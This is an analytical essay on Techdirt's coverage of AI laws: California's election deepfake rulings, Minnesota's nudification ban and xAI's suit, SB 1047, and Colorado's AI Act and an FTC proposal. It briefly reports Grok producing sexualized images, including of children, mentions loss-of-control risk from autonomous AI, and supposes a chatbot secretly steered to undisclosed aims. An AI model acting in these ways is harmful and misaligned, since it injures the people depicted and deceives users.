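Mendez and Masnick agree on lies about voting procedure. The case for fact-checking and counterspeech is the least convincing part of Mendez's reasoning. He relied on Ayers, who had called Community Notes and Grok, X's chatbot, "scalable solutions". He did not address the evidence that notes often arrive late, though he didn't strictly have to, because the State had the burden of proof and had offered little evidence that the alternatives would fail.

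Mendez also held the law too vague, because whether a fake harms a candidate's prospects depends on who is watching. A fabricated clip of a candidate calling for open borders might please some voters and repel others. At the hearing, the State's lawyer declined to say whether AB 2839 covered Kohls's Harris video. This was damaging because the governor had told the public that it did, and the State's own 2024 brief had said a voter could have taken the video for real. The opinion isn't quite consistent either. Mendez cited the video as proof that nobody could tell what the law covered, but a few pages earlier he had found that the plaintiffs' parodies, including the Harris video, would violate it.

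Mendez struck down the parody label again, this time under strict scrutiny, because it "would kill the joke". California offered to give up the rule on text size and keep the rest, but he refused with good reason. With the ban itself gone, the label would have burdened satirists while leaving malicious forgers free to post without one. He also struck down the audio rule, which he had spared in 2024 and Masnick had overlooked, so it lasted less than eleven months. It applied to candidates who publish fakes of themselves and left out more harmful material.

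The final injunction is narrower than the first. In October 2024 Mendez barred the State from enforcing nearly all of AB 2839 against anyone. In August 2025 he barred it from enforcing the law "against the named Plaintiffs", meaning Kohls, the Bee and Rickert. Two months earlier, the Supreme Court had ruled in *Trump v. CASA* that federal judges should not issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs need. Mendez did not cite that decision, but it probably explains the change.

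The limit leaves an odd gap, because AB 2839 relied heavily on private lawsuits. The injunction binds only state officials and those acting with them, so it would not stop a voter from suing someone over a deepfake. The defendant would cite Mendez's opinion in state court and would most likely win.

### Masnick's predictions against the results

| What Masnick argued or expected | What happened |
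|---|---|
| AB 2839 violates the First Amendment | Mendez agreed, provisionally in 2024 and finally in 2025 |
| AB 2655 violates the First Amendment | Undecided; the law fell under Section 230 |
| Exemptions for the media undermine AB 2655 | Untested for AB 2655; Mendez counted lenient rules for broadcasters and candidates against AB 2839 |
| States have more room to ban lies about voting procedure | Mendez named such a ban as a narrower option |
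| Newsom's boasts cost the State an easy win on standing | The State did not contest Kohls's standing, and Mendez did not base his reasoning on the boasts |
| Bonta would appeal the 2024 injunction | The State fought on before Mendez; its 2025 appeal concerns AB 2655 |

Masnick does not seem to have covered the later rulings. In April 2026, one of Techdirt's topic pages for the case listed only the October 2024 post, though he or a colleague may have written about the rulings under another heading.

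### Other states

Mendez's rulings do not bind courts elsewhere. Alliance Defending Freedom cites a January 2026 decision from Hawaii, *Babylon Bee v. Lopez*, to support its free-speech arguments against AB 2655, but no consensus was emerging across state laws by September 2026, according to Shapanka in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*.

Kohls did worse in Minnesota, where spreading an election deepfake can be a crime. He and a state legislator, Mary Franson, sued there, and in January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino refused them a preliminary injunction. The Minnesota law covers only fakes that a reasonable person would believe. Provinzino concluded that Kohls's labelled parodies were not among them, so he had no standing to ask for the injunction, and that Franson had waited too long to ask. X brought its own challenge to the law that April.

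This is close to the argument Masnick thought Newsom had forfeited in California. It worked in Minnesota, where a governor's posts played no part, but the wording of the two statutes probably matters more than the posts. California's AB 2839 required a label on parody, which makes sense only if some parody can fool a reasonable person.

Vermont chose to require labels in a law passed in 2026. Its legislators had access to the *Kohls* opinion, because the committee papers for their bill, S.23, include a copy. Mendez objected in that opinion that California's label would single out satirists and candidates when the State could have required labels on deceptive material generally. A broad labelling law would avoid that defect. But he also held that a compelled label on noncommercial speech faces strict scrutiny even when the label is true, so a broad law would still have to pass the test that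 AB 2839 failed.

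## What has Techdirt said about AI bills in Colorado, Minnesota and elsewhere?

Masnick has criticized several AI measures unrelated to elections, but not always on First Amendment grounds. He opposed SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on the safety of large AI models, because he thought it was bad policy. He thinks Minnesota's 2026 ban on "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of real people, is unconstitutional. He called Colorado's law on discrimination by automated systems "questionable", but only in passing in a post attacking a federal agency.

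### SB 1047 and catastrophic risk

SB 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against disasters such as an AI-assisted attack that killed many people. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut their models down, and the attorney general could have sued them. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, twelve days after he signed the election deepfake laws.

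Masnick was glad that Newsom vetoed AI bill 1047. In Techdirt's *Gavin Newsom Vetoes Terrible AI Bill 1047, But Brace For Something Worse*, he wrote that the bill treated "fairy tales and moral panics" as real dangers and assumed that bureaucracy could prevent bad results. He also thought some critics were right to worry that it would stifle open-source AI and entrench a few giant companies.

He didn't explain the open-source problem. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut people off, but it can't do either once anyone can download the model, and users can strip out the safeguards. Making developers answer for disasters is therefore a much heavier burden on companies that release their models for download. Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, a critic's newsletter post, argued that the liability rules would make it "challenging, if not impossible"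 to open-source the most advanced future models. It also objected that the bill required developers to comply with safety standards that did not exist yet.

Supporters replied that the bill would affect almost no one. A committee analysis for the California Assembly called its requirements "not onerous", partly because they covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. That is a good answer for a university lab or a small startup, but less convincing for a large company that wants to give away its best model.

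The same analysis treated it as a serious possibility that people could lose control of autonomous AI systems, which could lead to human extinction. Some of the best-known researchers in the field also took this risk seriously. *In Support of SB 1047*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, listed Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the bill's backers, although OpenAI, where Aaronson had worked, opposed it.

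Masnick described the supporters as mostly "AI doomers", AI haters and "technically illiterate concern trolls", plus a few people with legitimate interests. That is a poor description of Hinton, Bengio and Russell. They could be wrong about the danger, but Masnick's post gives no reason to think so. He was a little more even-handed about the bill's opponents, saying some "went a little overboard" about how terrible it would be.

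He also theorized that such bills appear because people believe they missed their chance to regulate social media, so they overcorrect with AI. This may fit some AI bills, but Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story* suggests that SB 1047 began more simply, when someone explained the risks of AI to a state senator, who took the explanation to heart and spent the next few months thinking about how to help.

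Newsom and Masnick disliked the bill for nearly opposite reasons. Newsom said in his veto message that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller models might prove just as dangerous, which is an argument for regulating more models. Masnick didn't think the exclusion of smaller models was the bill's main problem, though he agreed with Newsom that rules for such a new technology have to be adaptable.

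Masnick correctly warned that a new version of SB 1047 would arrive the next year. In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, another Wiener bill, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It is milder than SB 1047, so it was not the "something worse" in Masnick's headline.

### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Minnesota's House File (HF) 1606, the first law of its kind in the country, took effect on August 1, 2026. It bars anyone who controls a website, app or program from letting users "nudify" a picture of an identifiable person, or from advertising a service that does. Nudifying means showing an intimate part that the original picture did not show, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe it belonged to the person pictured. Elizabeth Nolan Brown, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, noted that the intimate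 parts include the groin, inner thigh and breast of any "human being", so a picture of a shirtless man may count.

Minnesota can seek up to $500,000 per violation of its "nudify" ban, and the people depicted can also sue. The penalties fund services for victims of sexual assault and abuse, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI sues Minnesota over the first US ‘nudify’ ban*.

Representative Jessica Hanson, the bill's chief author, told a committee in February that the apps were available in nearly every app store and that legislators were "already arriving too late". Three women then testified that a man they had trusted for years had made sexual images of them and dozens of others. He had taken one woman's picture from a family photo on her private Facebook account. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026)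 recounts this testimony. It also cites an estimate, given to legislators, that Grok, an image-editing tool made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced about 3 million realistic sexualized images in its first 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. Legislators across both chambers voted 197 to 1 for the bill.

In Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026), Masnick wrote that the tools were bad and that people should shun those who use them, along with Musk and Grok. But he called the law "ridiculously overbroad" and thought it would let Musk pose as "a First Amendment martyr".

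Masnick's main complaint was that HF 1606 makes no exception for cases where the person in the picture agreed. If a woman uploads a photo of herself in a winter coat and asks an AI tool to show her in a bikini, the company behind the tool may have broken the law. His other examples included a *South Park* parody with a fake video of Donald Trump wandering naked through a desert, and a picture Trump had posted of himself and others swimming in the Lincoln Memorial reflecting pool.

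Masnick added that news coverage had wrongly described HF 1606 as a law against child sexual abuse material. Such material was already illegal, and no part of HF 1606 applies only to images of minors. He thought a narrow law against AI-generated abuse images of children might have survived in court.

The size of the penalty makes the law's breadth more serious. Masnick pointed out in a second post that the penalty applies to each "access, download, or use", so a single edit that the person pictured wanted could lead to an enormous total. He wrote as if every violation cost $500,000, but that is the maximum, and a bikini picture would presumably cost far less than a fake pornographic video. xAI also says that the law imposes strict liability (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*), which would mean a company could owe money for an image that it had tried to block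 and didn't know about.

### The 2020 ruling as a model

Masnick's model of a valid law also comes from Minnesota. The state makes it a crime to share private sexual images of people without their consent. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court refused to treat such images as a new category of unprotected speech. It applied strict scrutiny, the test that California's AB 2839 later failed, and upheld the law anyway. Techdirt quotes the court's main reasons:

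- the law defined the images precisely, and covered them only if the person sharing them knew or should have known that the subject expected privacy;
- the person had to share the image intentionally, so carelessness was not enough;
- seven exemptions protected, among others, journalists, teachers, scientists and people seeking medical treatment;
- the law applied only if the subject had not consented.

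Masnick argued that legislators had ignored the roadmap the court gave them. His point about the exemptions is well supported. If a patient planning breast reconstruction used an app to preview the result on her own photo, HF 1606's definition would seem to cover it, although legislators did not pass the law to stop that.

Consent is harder to write into a law about tools than into one about sharing images. Someone who shares a private picture of a former partner usually knows whether the partner agreed, but a company running an image editor sees only a photo and a request, and the user can lie. If the law excused every image whose maker claimed to have consent, abusers would falsely claim it. Legislators could have made companies liable only when they knew that an image was nonconsensual or recklessly ignored the signs, but companies might then avoid looking for those signs.

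The State's best argument, made by the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, is that the harm begins when the tool makes the image, before anyone shares it. The Office compares laws against sharing to setting out buckets instead of fixing the leak. More than half of victims don't know who targeted them, according to testimony before the legislature, so a law that punishes only the person who shares an image often can't be enforced. This is a real reason to go further than the 2020 model, though it doesn't explain why the law should cover images that their subjects wanted.

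The State's lawyers replied that a consenting adult can take a nude photo instead, and that a satirist can use Photoshop. The law does exempt images that depend substantially on a human creator's own skill. But with this reply the lawyers conceded that HF 1606 covers consensual AI images. They were less consistent about satire, writing first that a picture of a politician as a shirtless strongman was acceptable "so long as" nobody made it with automatic tools, and then that the law exempts parody altogether because it covers only realistic images.

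They also argued that the law regulates what a tool can do, not what anyone says, just as a ban on selling lock picks doesn't regulate the books in a burgled bookstore. If the courts agree, strict scrutiny does not apply and the State can defend the law much more easily. But the law identifies the forbidden function by what the picture shows. It allows a tool that realistically adds a hat but bans one that realistically removes a shirt, which looks like a content-based rule.

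Minnesota can point to many more valid uses of its law than California could, which helps its defense because xAI, like Kohls, brought a facial challenge. xAI's own complaint mentions more than 70,000 reports it made to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in 2026. California had no comparable evidence of unlawful election deepfakes.

But the State's lawyers misread the 2020 ruling. They cited it to show that the Constitution does not protect nonconsensual sexual images, even though the court wrote, in the passages Masnick quotes, that the State had failed to prove this. The ruling shows that a state can ban many of these images if its law is narrow enough.

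The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota ended up close to Masnick's view. It supported an earlier version of the bill in February, but after xAI sued, it said the final version did not strike the right balance between free speech and remedies for victims. Masnick thought the group should have realized this before giving its support.

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect. It asked for a temporary restraining order, a short emergency order that would have kept the State from enforcing the law against it. Judge Donovan Frank refused on July 31. xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the bill, wrote Frank (2026), in *Order*, and the delay suggested that the harm was not immediate. He cited the earlier Minnesota ruling on election deepfakes, in which Kohls's fellow plaintiff had also waited too long.

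Masnick discussed the refusal in Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026). He thought it "kind of silly" of Musk to wait, but said that last-minute challenges to such laws were common. He found the judge's reasoning odd, since xAI faced huge penalties from the next day. He was also skeptical of xAI, because it had said the law would force it to restrict Grok but then announced no restrictions. eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* later reported that the company had changed Grok in Minnesota.

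After a hearing on August 19, Frank denied a preliminary injunction on September 4. He again relied on the delay and found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later ruling could not repair. He also thought that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). But he did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment. He called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later, as MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reported.

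xAI appealed the same day. Frank refused to suspend the law during the appeal, but on October 2 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, did so. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Courts deciding on such orders normally consider who is likely to win, so this one is mildly encouraging for Masnick's view of the law. No court has yet ruled on that view.

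### Colorado, the FTC and federal preemption

The Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205), passed in 2024, required companies that build or use AI for important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans and housing, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from using an automated system. For example, a bank's software might turn down more applicants from one ethnic group because it gives weight to where they live. Companies using these systems also had to assess the risks, tell people that AI was involved, and give those they decided against an explanation and a way to appeal.

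The case for such duties is that rejected applicants can rarely see how the software made its decision, so they have little chance of proving discrimination on their own. One objection is that the duties cost money even when the software is fair, and another is that a company may be held responsible for effects it never intended. xAI challenged the act in court, and a stay halted enforcement in April 2026. Colorado then replaced the act with a narrower law, SB 26-189.

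Masnick made his remark about Colorado three months after the stay, in Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy. In the draft, the FTC argues that AI companies have led people to expect truthful answers, so a company that steers its model toward other, undisclosed aims may be deceiving them. The agency lists compliance with Colorado's revised act as one possible motive for doing so.

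Masnick called the proposal "wildly unconstitutional". He relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that it is not the government's job to decide the right balance of private expression. He also argued that deception requires a false statement that matters to the customer, whereas the FTC had merely asserted what customers expect. The FTC's statement would not be binding, but he thought companies would censor their chatbots to avoid an investigation.

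Keith Fentonmiller, a former FTC lawyer, had made a similar argument five days earlier in a Techdirt guest post, *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026). He wrote that the proposal did not identify a single deceived consumer. He also recalled that in 2004 the FTC declined to challenge Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" because that would have meant judging the news itself.

The FTC is partly right, because a company that advertised neutral product advice and secretly trained its chatbot to favor one brand would be committing ordinary deception. The draft would also let companies protect themselves by disclosing their aims. But Masnick's objection is strongest on disputed political questions, where "accuracy" is much harder for an agency to judge than a hidden advertising deal.

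His First Amendment argument could also apply to a state. If Colorado told companies how a chatbot should discuss immigration, *Moody* would be as much of an obstacle as it is for the FTC. A rule about who gets a loan is easier to defend, because denying a loan is an act with consequences, not just an opinion. Masnick did not discuss this. Techdirt called the Colorado law "admittedly questionable" in a parenthesis, without saying why.

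Masnick saw the passage on Colorado as a back door to President Trump's goal of blocking state AI laws, which he said the president "cannot unilaterally do". Congress had considered preempting those laws but had not done so. His objection is about who has the power to block state laws, so it applies equally to the ones he dislikes. It is also consistent with the outcome for AB 2655, which was struck down under Section 230, a statute that Congress had passed. A nonbinding policy statement cannot override state law in that way.

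The Justice Department made a related complaint in the Minnesota case, telling the court that HF 1606 goes further than federal law and that heavy state regulation could slow the AI industry, Constantin reported. It took no position on the injunction. States may generally go further than federal law unless Congress has ruled that out, and the effect on the industry is a question of policy. Neither point establishes xAI's claim, which Masnick supports, that the ban violates the First Amendment.
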